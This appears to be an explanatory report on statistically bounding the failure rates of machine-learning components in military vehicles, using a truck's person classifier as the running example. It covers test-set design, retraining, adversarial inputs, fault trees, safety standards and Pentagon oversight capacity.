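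Other checks in the guidebook give weaker evidence that test data match the conditions of use. One is whether the training, validation and test portions of a dataset are statistically similar. If the developers filmed only in Arizona and divided the footage at random, the portions would pass this check, but the truck could still fail in Norway. For synthetic data, the Department of Defense recommends using principal components analysis, which summarises the main patterns of variation, and comparing the results with those for real data. This can reveal that a simulator is crude, but it can miss errors in rare conditions because they barely affect the main patterns.

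Statistical comparisons have trouble detecting that a rare condition is missing from the test set. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 encounters in use involves someone lying in the road, and the test set of 2,995 encounters includes none of these. A representative random sample of that size would also include none 5% of the time, so their absence is only modest evidence of a mismatch. Yet if the classifier misses everyone who lies down, those misses alone produce a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The guidebook's advice to involve users and operators in reviewing the data may therefore be more useful than the formal tests, because a driver who has worked on the route can name conditions that are missing.

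Both documents still appeared to be current in 2026. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, still included the manual in July 2026, with no changes recorded. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry dates from April 2026, lists the guidebook and no replacement for it. According to the guidebook, the department had not yet issued official guidance on how to validate data for machine learning, which leaves each program to choose its own methods.

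The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later editions. Both documents therefore cover the truck's classifier but not a language model that recommends targets. According to Kane and Chaudhry, US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a 2026 campaign against Iran.

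Programs that the manual does cover may not always follow it. In January 2026 the Pentagon set up a Barrier Removal Board, which Kane and Chaudhry say can waive testing requirements not set by statute. If that power extends to the manual, a program could get permission to skip the independent test set. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Officials acknowledged that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. That finding concerns the guidelines in general, so it does not show how many projects lack a representative test set.

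### Test sets with extra unusual cases

According to the manual, the independent test set should be representative, but it should also contain new kinds of examples, unlike the training data, to show that the system is robust to changing conditions. It should also allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. These are good things to test, but adding them changes the mix of inputs in the test set, which makes a failure rate harder to calculate.

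Suppose the truck's independent set has 4,000 encounters drawn at random from ordinary use and 1,000 unusual ones that the testers staged, with people crawling, carrying ladders or half hidden by smoke. The classifier misses 4 of the ordinary encounters and 50 of the unusual ones, for a combined rate of 54 in 5,000, or 1.1%. If the unusual encounters make up 1 in 200 of those in use, the failure rate in use is

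0.995 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00125

or about 1 in 800. The combined figure is nearly nine times too high. It would change again if the testers staged another 1,000 unusual encounters, although neither the classifier nor its use had changed.

An enriched set can also make a component seem more reliable than it is. If the testers stage 1,000 easy variations, such as people in brightly coloured hats, the extra successes lower the combined failure rate. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct answers over a specific dataset, so a contractor could report the system's accuracy with or without the added variations and still meet the definition.

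Testers can avoid both problems by recording where each example came from, reporting the two groups separately and combining them only with weights from the operational profile. If nobody can estimate how often the staged situations occur, testers can use the 50 misses to identify situations the classifier handles poorly, but not to estimate a failure rate. They can still estimate a rate from the 4,000 ordinary encounters alone, as long as they drew those encounters at random and kept the unusual cases that turned up naturally.

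The manual's definition of a new example also needs care, because it compares the example with the training data rather than with the inputs met in use. An image can be unlike anything in training and still be common in the field. If the developers trained the classifier in a desert and the army sends the truck to Norway, many of the images it meets will show snow, which is new to the classifier. Testers should include such images in the representative part of the set, in the proportion in which the truck will meet them, instead of reserving them for a robustness test.

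## When the component or its use changes after the test

A test result describes one version of a component in one mix of conditions, and both usually change during a system's service life. Developers retrain the classifier, the army sends the truck somewhere new, or an enemy learns how to fool the classifier. The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E requires program offices to keep managing risk after a system enters service, and to consider changes in software, users, mishap data and "mission(s) or profile(s)". If a known hazard turns out to be riskier than the program assessed, the responsible authority must formally accept the revised risk. The paragraphs of the standard that set these requirements contain no rule for deciding how much of the old test evidence still applies.

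### A retrained network

A retrained network, like software after a fix, is statistically a new component with its own unknown failure probability, even if its name and architecture are unchanged. The program must therefore make sure its safety staff hear about new weights, for example by including them in the process that approves software changes.

The old record still seems relevant, because the same team probably trained both versions on many of the same images. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, report that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They partly sympathise with the objection that this is too strict, since small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do. It is hard to work out how much the old evidence is worth.

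Evidence about the old version is most useful when the new version can fail only where the old one did. Suppose engineers leave the truck's classifier unchanged and add an independent radar that can also apply the brakes. The truck should then fail to stop only for people it would have failed to stop for before, so its failure probability cannot have risen, whatever it was. A mistake in the new design could invalidate this argument, but Salako and colleagues expect such cases to be rare.

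Retraining a network does not guarantee that it will be at least as good as its predecessor. Developers can perhaps argue that most networks retrained on more data have improved, but this one could be an exception.

Testers can get more direct evidence by running both versions on the same fresh footage, because

P(new version misses) ≤ P(old version misses) + P(new version misses, old version detects)

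Suppose the old version passed a test of 2,995 encounters without a miss, which bounds the first term on the right at 1 in 1,000. The army's trucks then record about 30,000 more encounters, which nobody labels. The two versions disagree in 40 of them, and reviewers find that in 6 of those the new version missed someone the old one detected. The last term is then at most about 4 in 10,000, and the new version's failure probability is at most about 1.4 in 1,000. (Each bound has 95% confidence, so the sum has at least 90%.) A fresh test would need about 1,650 labelled encounters without a miss to support the same claim, but the reviewers here looked at only 40. The method needs far more footage, but a fleet already in service can record it cheaply.

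### Two versions and two cities

Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to a vehicle that has a clean record as version A and is then changed to version B. The same mathematics applies if the vehicle is unchanged but moves from city A to city B.

As in their earlier example, the assessor is 90% confident that version A meets a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to claim with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The assessor also has a confidence φ that version B is no worse than A. The table shows how many miles B must drive without a death to support the same claim. The second column and the truck figures come from their formula. For the truck, version A of the classifier starts with 830 clean encounters.

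| Confidence φ that B is no worse | Worst-case confidence in B before it drives | Further miles for B | Further truck encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 94% | about 19 million | about 240 |
| 80% | 74% | about 170 million | about 2,200 |

The last row looks paradoxical because version B needs 170 million miles while version A needed only 69 million, even though A has a clean record and B is probably no worse.

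The explanation lies in the worst prior that the assessor's beliefs allow. Let θ be the confidence that A meets its goal ε, p the human death rate, p_l the lowest possible death rate, and a and b the clean miles driven by A and B. The worst-case confidence in B is X / (X + Y + Z), where each term represents one possibility:

- X = (φ + θ − 1) · (1 − ε)^(a + b): both versions only just meet the goal.
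- Y = (1 − θ) · (1 − p)^(a + b): both are slightly worse than human drivers.
- Z = (1 − φ) · (1 − p_l)^a · (1 − p)^b: A is almost perfect, but B is slightly worse than human drivers.

With θ at 90% and φ at 80%, the three possibilities start with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. Version A's failure-free miles make the second possibility less likely but not the third, because an almost perfect A would have driven those miles without failure anyway. Only miles driven by B can rule out the third possibility.

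The assessor was also 90% confident in version A before it drove at all. The assessor's confidence in B comes only from its link to A, and in the worst case it is 70%. If the assessor could justify 90% for B directly, B would need 69 million miles and A's record would be unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues advise against discarding the old evidence but see some value in comparing the results with and without it.

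A very long record for A can even reduce confidence in B. With φ at 80%, the worst-case confidence in B would be only 54% after 10 billion clean miles by A. Such a record suggests that A is almost perfect, so B could more easily be worse than A.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that this effect disappears if the assessor can defend the stronger belief that, whatever A's true failure rate, B is no worse than A with probability φ. Confidence in B then keeps rising with A's clean record, but it levels off at φ until B has a record of its own. The added radar could justify this belief, but a general observation that retrained networks are usually better could not, because A may have been an unusually good network and B only a typical one.

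### Letting the fleet grow with the evidence

Koopman and Wagner (2020) note in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that developers can resolve the uncertainty about a vehicle's safety only by deploying it at scale, but this uncertainty is itself a reason not to deploy it. A common response is to start with a few vehicles and add more as long as nothing goes wrong.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculated how fast such a fleet may grow. The assessor starts with some confidence that the vehicle has no design fault that could ever cause a mishap, and says nothing about how bad it would be otherwise. A fault that caused frequent mishaps would already have shown up, and one that caused them extremely rarely would be unlikely to do so soon, so the worst case lies somewhere in between. The amount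 of future operation that the assessor can trust is then a fixed multiple, k, of the clean operation so far. For 95% confidence that no mishap will occur:

| Prior confidence that the vehicle has no dangerous fault | Future operation, as a multiple of past operation | Future time, if the fleet grows steadily from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |

With 92% prior confidence and a fixed number of vehicles, two clean months therefore support another ten months of driving. If vehicles enter service at a constant rate, the total distance driven grows with the square of time, and the multiple in calendar time falls from k to √(k + 1) − 1. One clean year then supports about another year and a half.

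A sudden expansion uses up this margin. In one example, five vehicles run for 24 months, then ten more enter service every month, and the period the assessor can trust drops to 10 months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months. The problem would be sharper for an army at war. If its trucks have driven for a year without failure and the multiple is 5, it can trust them for five more years at the same pace, but for only six months if they start driving ten times as much. Even the six-month figure assumes that the roads and the enemy's behaviour stay the same.

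Bishop and colleagues think the method suits a heavy vehicle in a mine better than a car in traffic, because the prior confidence would again have to come from a simple safety monitor. In this version of the method, a single mishap also reduces confidence to zero, and developers would then presumably retrain the network. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure probability rise and fall without lasting improvement. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) extends this line of work to systems that change.

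### A move to a new theatre

If the component stays the same and only its surroundings change, the old record can still count as evidence, even without a new test. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a vehicle that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that its failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that the probability is no higher in summer than in winter. To support a claim of at most 1 in 1,000, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 failure-free summer ones.

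The saving is modest and depends on the 90% figure. The paper supports that figure by supposing that dangerous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Summer looks safer on these numbers, but another assessor could as easily conclude 80% or 95% from them, and the paper leaves a method for deriving the figure to future work. The argument would not work for a move to more dangerous conditions, such as an army moving its trucks from Arizona to Norway in November.

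Testers can prepare for a harsher theatre by making the original test harder than any expected use. Salako and colleagues show that if a test contains more of the difficult conditions than the component will meet in use, the component's failure probability in use cannot be higher than in the test. This holds only if the failure rate within each condition stays the same. For example, if half of the test encounters took place at night, the bound on failure probability would still hold in any theatre where less than half of encounters do, provided the nights are similar.

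The program also has to detect when the mix of conditions goes outside the tested range. For the truck, a clock may be enough. Suppose the classifier misses 1 person in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night, and the program's bound is based on 10% of encounters happening at night. In the new theatre, 9 of a truck's first 20 encounters happen at night. If the night share were still 10%, the chance of nine or more would be below 1 in 10,000, so the program should stop relying on the bound. At a night share of 45%, the miss rate would be about 0.46% instead of 0.11%, but the truck would still have a 91% chance of missing no one in those 20 encounters.

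The calculation treats the encounters as independent, so they should come from several days rather than one long night drive. A clock detects only a change in the hours of driving. If people in the new theatre wear white camouflage and the classifier never detects them, their encounters will not appear in the log. The program would need another source of data, such as the radar or reports from soldiers on the route.

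### Waiting for failures to accumulate

Counting failures can in principle reveal any kind of change, including ones nobody thought to monitor, but it is slow when failures are rare. Suppose the army's 20 trucks have a total of 600 encounters a week, and the classifier's miss rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The first miss after the change would come in less than two weeks on average, but one miss would be weak evidence of a change, because the old rate also produced about three a year. The third would come after about 3,000 encounters, or five weeks. At the old rate, the chance of three or more misses in 3,000 encounters is only about 0.4%, so the program would then have good reason to think something had changed.

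If the rate rose from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the third miss would take 300,000 encounters, or nearly ten years. The delay is also longer if some misses go unreported, as when a person simply steps out of the truck's way. If the army learns of only one miss in ten, a five-week delay becomes almost a year.

Mishap reports are slower still, since most misses don't end in a collision. The Department of Defense requires a program to reassess a risk when such reports show that it is higher than previously recognised. For a rare hazard, a program that waits for mishap reports could operate at ten times the accepted risk for years. It would do better to decide in advance on triggers that can be detected sooner, such as a share of night operation outside the tested range or a rise in how often the radar stops the truck for someone the classifier missed.

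### An opponent who chooses the inputs

An average over the operational profile is a useful forecast when the inputs vary for reasons unrelated to the classifier's errors, such as rain and darkness, but not when an opponent can choose inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 roadside objects looks enough like a person to make the truck brake. In peacetime this is a minor nuisance, but an enemy who wants to stop a convoy can discover that a coat on a fence post works and put one on every road. Nearly every trip then includes a needless stop, even though the network has not changed. Because every truck carries the same weights, the trick works on the whole fleet.

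The relevant quantity is then the failure rate under the opponent's best available tactic:

max over a of Σ w(x | a) · f(x)

Here a is a tactic within the opponent's abilities, and w(x | a) is the probability of input x when the opponent uses it. The failure probability can be less than 1 because the weather and the light still vary. If the opponent could choose the exact image that reaches the network, the failure probability would be 1 if even one failing image existed. Successive demands are also no longer independent, because an opponent who has succeeded once will try the same tactic again.

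Random testing gives little protection against such an opponent. Suppose the opponent can try m random objects on a captured truck before choosing one. The chance that at least one of them fools the classifier is at most m times p, where p is now the share of objects that fool it. By the rule of three, p is at most about 3/n after n tests without a failure. To keep the opponent's chance of success below 5%, the testers therefore need about 60 failure-free tests for each try the opponent gets. An opponent who studies the first few near misses will need fewer tries than one who picks objects at random.

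The army can raise the score at which the classifier reports a person, so that the truck ignores coats on posts. But this changes the component, so the old bound on how often it misses people no longer applies.

A defender of statistical testing can reply that testers can still bound the failure probability for a declared set of conditions and opponent abilities. They might assume, for example, that the enemy has not captured a truck and can only place or alter objects by the road. They then list 20 tactics and stage about 600 trials of each. If the truck handles all 12,000 correctly, they can claim with 95% confidence that no listed tactic works more than 1 time in 100. They don't have to predict how often the enemy will use each tactic, because the bound applies to every one.

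This claim is meaningful, but its bound for each tactic is still an average over the ways the soldiers in the trial carried it out. An enemy who practises may find a way of hanging a coat that works every time. Testers can reduce this gap by giving a team of soldiers the truck and a fixed number of days to find the best version of each tactic, though the result then depends on the team's skill. The claim also leaves out tactics that nobody listed. Intelligence analysts have to estimate the probability that a real enemy will invent one, or capture a truck, because staged trials cannot measure it.

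The Department of Defense defines a mishap as an event that causes unintentional harm, so damage an enemy inflicts on purpose arguably falls outside the standard's risk matrix. But if an enemy's trick makes the truck hit a bystander, the collision still fits the definition because the army did not intend the harm. The list of changes that a program must consider after fielding is open-ended and includes the mission profile, though it does not mention enemy tactics. A credible report that an enemy has captured a truck is therefore a good reason to reassess the risk before any mishap occurs.

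## What a measured bound can do in a military risk assessment

To use a bound on the classifier's miss rate in a risk assessment, an analyst has to decide how much risk is acceptable in each encounter and what else could prevent a collision.

### From a vehicle's life to one encounter

Suppose the truck will meet 1,000 people in its path during its service life, and the program's goal is to keep the probability of a fatal collision in that time below 1 in 1,000. If every encounter carries the same risk, the probability of a death in each one must be at most one in a million. The analyst cautiously assumes that the truck kills anyone it fails to stop for.

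If only the classifier can stop the truck, it must miss no more than one person in a million, and the testers need about 3 million independent encounters without a miss. Engineers could add an emergency stop, a laser scanner with its own connection to the brakes, that fails for 1 person in 1,000. If the two safeguards fail independently, the probability that both fail is the product of their failure rates, so the classifier can miss up to 1 person in 1,000. But if the emergency stop fails for 10% of the people the classifier misses, the classifier can miss no more than 1 person in 100,000.

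| Protection | Highest acceptable miss rate for the classifier | Clean encounters at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |
| With a stop that fails for 10% of the people the classifier misses | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| With a stop that fails independently, once in 1,000 encounters | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |

The stop could have an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000 in both of the last two rows, so testing it alone would not tell the analyst which row applies.

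The program also has to demonstrate the stop's failure rate, which takes about 3,000 more encounters. For both bounds to hold with 95% confidence, each must hold with 97.5% confidence, which takes about 3,690 encounters without a failure. The two bounds don't have to be equal as long as their product is one in a million. Driving a truck at a dummy usually costs more than labelling recorded footage, so the program might show 1 in 100 for the stop with about 370 staged encounters, and 1 in 10,000 for the classifier with about 37,000 recorded ones.

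A probability just under 1 in 1,000 per vehicle life is Remote under MIL-STD-882E, so the risk would be Serious. To reach Improbable, the risk per encounter would have to fall below one in a billion. Even with the independent stop, the classifier would need about 3 million encounters without a failure to show this, and the risk would still be Medium. The analyst should also state whether the figure covers one vehicle or the whole fleet. If each of 20 trucks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone over its life, the chance that at least one of them does is about 1 in 50.

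The tests do not replace the level-of-rigor tasks either. A classifier backed by one independent stop is at best Semi-Autonomous, so if its failure could cause a death, it stays at criticality index 1 and needs all the analysis that index requires.

### Two safeguards in the same dust

The saving from 3 million encounters to 3,000 comes entirely from the assumption of independence. A single shared difficulty can undo most of it. Suppose thick dust covers 1% of the truck's encounters, and in dust the classifier and the scanner each fail for 1 person in 20. In clear air each fails for 1 in 2,000. Both then have an overall failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, as the program requires. Even if they fail independently within each condition, they fail together with probability

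0.99 × 0.0005² + 0.01 × 0.05² ≈ 0.000025

or about 1 in 40,000, which is 25 times the target. Over 1,000 encounters, the chance of a death is about 1 in 40, so the mishap is Probable and the risk is High.

The testers could try to measure how often the safeguards fail together. To show with 95% confidence that the stop fails for no more than 10% of the people the classifier misses, they need 29 missed people, all of whom the stop detects. A classifier that misses 1 person in 100,000 takes about 2.9 million encounters to produce 29 misses. This is no coincidence. If the classifier misses people with probability p, and the stop may fail for a share c of them, the testers need about 3/c misses, which takes about

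3 / (p · c)

encounters. Since p · c is the combined failure probability, the testers need as many encounters as they would to test the whole truck directly.

Butler and Finelli made the same argument about a computer that runs three separately written programs and takes a majority vote. Suppose each program runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the computer has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they may not be independent, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100. Long tests can also give false reassurance. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that a given pair fails together about once in 10 billion hours. If a shared weakness raised the rate to once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

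Butler and Finelli describe the best-known experiment on this question, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, and they failed together far more often than independence predicted. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Butler and Finelli point out that experiments like this are informative only when joint failures are common enough to observe. Such experiments can therefore refute independence, but can't confirm it for very reliable systems.

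Trained models have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The 60% figure should not be used in the truck's calculation, because it doesn't measure how often one model errs when the other does, and because language models answering exam questions differ greatly from cameras detecting people. But the findings are a good reason not to assume that a second network will catch the first one's mistakes just because another contractor trained it.

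A laser scanner that measures distance is a better backup than a second camera network, because a grey coat at dusk does not affect it much. The engineers still have to look for conditions that could defeat both, such as dust, mud on the sensors, a shared power supply or a person just beyond the crest of a hill. Knowing the shared condition reduces the amount of testing needed. If dust is the only one and is present in 1% of encounters, a joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000 dusty encounters would use up the whole risk budget. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes about 30,000 dusty encounters, a hundredth of the number needed for the whole truck. The army could also park the truck when it gets dusty, which in the example would reduce the combined failure probability to about 1 in 4 million, well within the target.

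### When analysts assume the software always fails

Safety engineers usually combine failure rates in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mishap back to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means all the failures below it must happen to cause the event above it, so the analyst multiplies their probabilities if they are independent. An OR gate means any one failure is enough, so the analyst adds the probabilities to get an approximate result.

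Many American military analysts assume that software always fails and enter a failure probability of 1. Smith (2018), in *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)*, cites paragraph 4.4 of MIL-STD-882E and a 2010 Pentagon handbook on software safety as grounds for this practice. The handbook requires a value of 1 "where no supporting analysis or assurance rationale is provided". A sound test result is a supporting analysis, so the wording permits a measured bound instead.

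Smith's own purpose was to check how much control a piece of software has. The software is probably Autonomous if its failure makes the mishap certain, and it belongs in a lower category if hardware and operators still make the mishap unlikely. Setting the software's failure probability to 1 is sensible for this purpose, because the check concerns how likely the mishap is when the software doesn't work.

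Smith also tried lower values in a fault tree for the accidental launch of a fictitious weapon. With each software failure probability set to 1, the probability of a launch was about one in a million. With each set to 1 in 10, it fell to about 4 in a trillion. This tenfold reduction made the launch about 270,000 times less likely only because the tree multiplies several software failure probabilities together as if the failures were independent. If the same faulty routine or trained network causes several of those failures, most of the reduction isn't real. Using 1 avoids this error because multiplying by 1 doesn't lower the launch probability.

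For the truck, however, the convention gives a useless answer. If the classifier always fails, the emergency stop has to handle all 1,000 encounters alone. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the stop has a 63% chance of failing at least once, and the analyst would get that figure whether the truck had an excellent classifier or none.

### Ashmore's case for a number

Ashmore (2014), of the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that extreme values also lead engineers to fix the wrong part. In Ashmore's example, a program and a mechanical part back each other up, and the system fails if both of them fail or if a third part fails. The mechanical part has a failure rate of 1 in 100, and the third part has a rate of 1 in 100,000.

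| Assumed failure rate of the program | Program and backup both fail | Where engineers would start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10³¹ | 1 in 10³³ | The third part |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | The program and its backup |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | The backup |

Some analysts enter values like 1 in 10³¹, which effectively assumes that the program never fails. If its real rate is 1 in 100, they will spend money on the third part when the program and its backup account for about ten times as much of the risk. Entering 1, which assumes that the program always fails, can be just as misleading. If the real rate is 1 in 100,000, the program and its backup fail together once in 10 million, and improving the backup achieves almost nothing. Ashmore asks only for an estimate within a factor of ten, which would avoid both mistakes.

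This is a convincing argument for measuring the classifier's failure rate, but Ashmore's evidence that measurement is practical comes from much simpler software. The laboratory tested a control algorithm already in service and checked every answer automatically. One processor core ran 320 cases a second, with most of the time spent on checking. At that speed, 32 cores could try all of the about 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no flags in under four hours. Neither the automatic check nor the exhaustive test would work for photographs.

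The method does suit the truck's emergency stop. If the stop's software decides from one 8-bit distance, one 8-bit speed and three flags, it has about 524,000 possible inputs, and a single processor core could test them all in half an hour. Those tests would show whether the stop's logic is correct for every input. Testers would still need the staged encounters to find out how often the scanner fails to register a person or the brakes fail to respond.

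Ashmore thinks standards are unlikely to require such numbers, because the methods do not work for every program. A team that does only what its standard requires may then miss a cheap way to reduce risk. This is a danger under MIL-STD-882E, which requires safety testing of software but not a count of failures.

### The conditions behind IEC 61508's numbers

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, allows statistical evidence about software more openly than the American military standard. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. A function that acts only on demand must fail less than once in 10 demands at level 1 and less than once in 10,000 at level 4. For functions that run continuously, the limits range from 1 failure in 100,000 hours to 1 in 100 million. Annex D of Part 7 gives guidance on using past operation to show that existing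 software is reliable enough. At 95% confidence, showing that software meets the strictest continuous level takes about 300 million hours of operation without a failure. If the truck's classifier worked alone, it would need a failure rate a hundred times lower than the limit for the strictest on-demand level.

Ladkin and Littlewood point out that software carrying out a safety function inherits a reliability requirement, but that the standard asks developers to use certain methods instead of showing that the software meets that requirement. They knew of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated this to assessors, and thought such demonstrations should be routine.

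They were just as critical of developers who collect a large number of operating hours and simply look up the level. In one of their examples, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, where it no longer performs its safety function. The supplier's operating record leaves out maintenance sessions, so a customer who accidentally sends that combination will see failures that do not appear in the record.

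In another example, the developer of a moderately critical program assured its assessors that the program did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, it soon stopped working properly. Millions of hours of peacetime operation would not have revealed the dependence, because nobody was jamming the signal, but an enemy probably would. A truck program should therefore run some of its encounters with jammers on, even if the classifier uses only camera images, because the computer it runs on may take its clock from GPS.

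One failure can also conceal another. If the truck's camera freezes just before a person appears, the log may record a camera fault but no missed detection. The testers cannot assume the classifier would have detected the person. They have to repeat the encounter with a working camera or leave it out of the count.

In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, Ladkin (2015) extends the argument to an operating system that has run for 100 million hours without failing at a certain function, several times what level 3 requires. But the sequence of inputs between startup and shutdown is so long that it almost certainly never repeats. Ladkin argues that the record would be valid only if exactly the same sequences occurred in the new use. The paper concludes that the method is close to infeasible for operating systems, although Annex D calls it "particularly appropriate"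 for them.

Ladkin's conclusion is right for a customer with a new application, but the reason is too strict. Past and future inputs have to come from the same distribution, but individual inputs do not have to recur. A camera never takes exactly the same photograph twice, yet a random sample of encounters still supports a bound. An operating system moved to a new machine does not meet the same-distribution condition, because different programs now send it different requests. Small known differences between the distributions can be harmless if the analyst loosens the bound to allow for them, although Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distributions be identical. This allowance does not cover their maintenance mode, because that input never appeared in the record.

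### Why civil aviation leaves the number out

Aviation authorities accept safety-critical software without a measured failure rate. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers assign each program a level from A to E according to how much harm its failure could cause. The level determines what they must specify, review and test, but does not represent a failure probability. Ashmore notes that leaving software out of the numerical assessment is also consistent with ARP 4761, the aviation industry's guide to safety assessment.

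This approach makes sense in aviation because the targets are far too strict to demonstrate by testing, and airliners have a long record of safe flight with software developed this way. Neither is a reason not to measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The safety record also comes from software whose code engineers could review, unlike a trained network.

European regulators have moved some way towards quantitative assessment of machine learning. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asked developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to quantify how well its performance should carry over to new data. This approach is closer to statistical testing than DO-178C is, but a developer still has to show that a bound on average performance is useful for assessing the errors that matter.

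In the fault tree for a military truck, it is reasonable to enter a failure probability of 1 for the classifier until there is test evidence, and then to replace it with the upper confidence bound. The analyst should state which conditions the bound covers, and should multiply it by another safeguard's failure rate only if the program can justify treating the two as independent. Otherwise, the analyst can assume a cautious figure, such as 10%, for how often that safeguard fails when the classifier does, and check how much the result depends on that figure.

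### What Pentagon guidance recommends

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) warns that components nobody can inspect have unknown performance in untested scenarios. Its remedies include realistic missions with other vehicles and simulated enemies, and certification task by task. Task-based certification would suit the truck well, because the army could approve it for supply runs on a closed base, where the bound applies, and withhold approval for a forest track until there are test results from one.

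The guidebook also recommends quantifying risks with growth curves. Testers count events such as major failures, wrong decisions and loss of control, plot how their rates change as engineers improve the system, and extend the curve to estimate when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense acknowledges that an unsuitable curve gives unreliable results and that most growth-curve models ignore changes in the environment.

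Butler and Finelli show how badly such a curve can mislead. In an earlier experiment, programmers removed six bugs from a program one at a time. The program's failure rate was about 26 in 10,000 after the third repair, and the next three repairs lowered it to 21, 12 and 8 in 10,000. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all six rates predicts less than 1 in 10,000 after the next repair, because the steep improvement at the start dominates the fit. That would be a twelvefold drop, although none of the last three repairs had even halved the rate. Butler and Finelli also calculated that, even if the line were correct, finding just the last bug that had to be removed to reach aviation's targets would take about 340,000 years.

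At more modest rates, a growth curve can help a program decide when its classifier is ready for the final test, but it cannot replace that test, because each retrained network is a new component.

### Staff, ranges and records

If a test range can stage 50 encounters a day, the 3,690 needed for the emergency stop would take about 74 days, which is long but feasible. Staging 300,000 would take 24 years at 250 working days a year, so a program that cannot justify assuming independence has to get most of its evidence from recorded driving.

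*Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, makes several recommendations that would help. Contracts should require suppliers to identify which parts of a system use AI, because testers may otherwise not know there is a trained component to test. The Pentagon should give testers and contractors shared, validated simulation tools so each program need not build its own. It should also revise range safety rules written for vehicles with crews. An uncrewed truck that hits a dummy endangers nobody on board, so simpler rules could allow more runs per day, provided the range keeps people out of the truck's way.

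The Pentagon meanwhile has fewer independent testers. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees testing of major weapons under realistic conditions. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, according to Government Accountability Office (GAO) figures quoted by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team, which would presumably handle an army truck, went from 19 posts to 4 and then to 5.

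The office also reduced the number of programs it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programs per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programs. Terrill (2026) reports in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the Pentagon defends the cuts as a way to save money. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats and critics of the cuts, asked for the analysis behind an estimated saving of more than $300 million a year.

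A truck program might escape this oversight. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track acquisition route. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a separate Pentagon office, which oversees the military's responsible use of AI, had filled 3 of its 10 posts at that time. Fewer outsiders are therefore available to ask whether 3,000 encounters were independent or whether the contractor had already seen the test images. These figures don't show that the tests themselves have become worse, since the army has its own testers.

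The methods remain official policy. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) commits the office to rigorous statistics and to checking simulations against physical tests, and describes live testing of every combat scenario as "simply not feasible". The office also plans to combine data from contractors' tests, government tests and early use in the field. The combined data could supply many of the encounters a truck program needs, but only if each record shows which version of the network was running and how the testers chose the encounter. Otherwise the data will mix several components and distributions, and no valid bound will follow from it.

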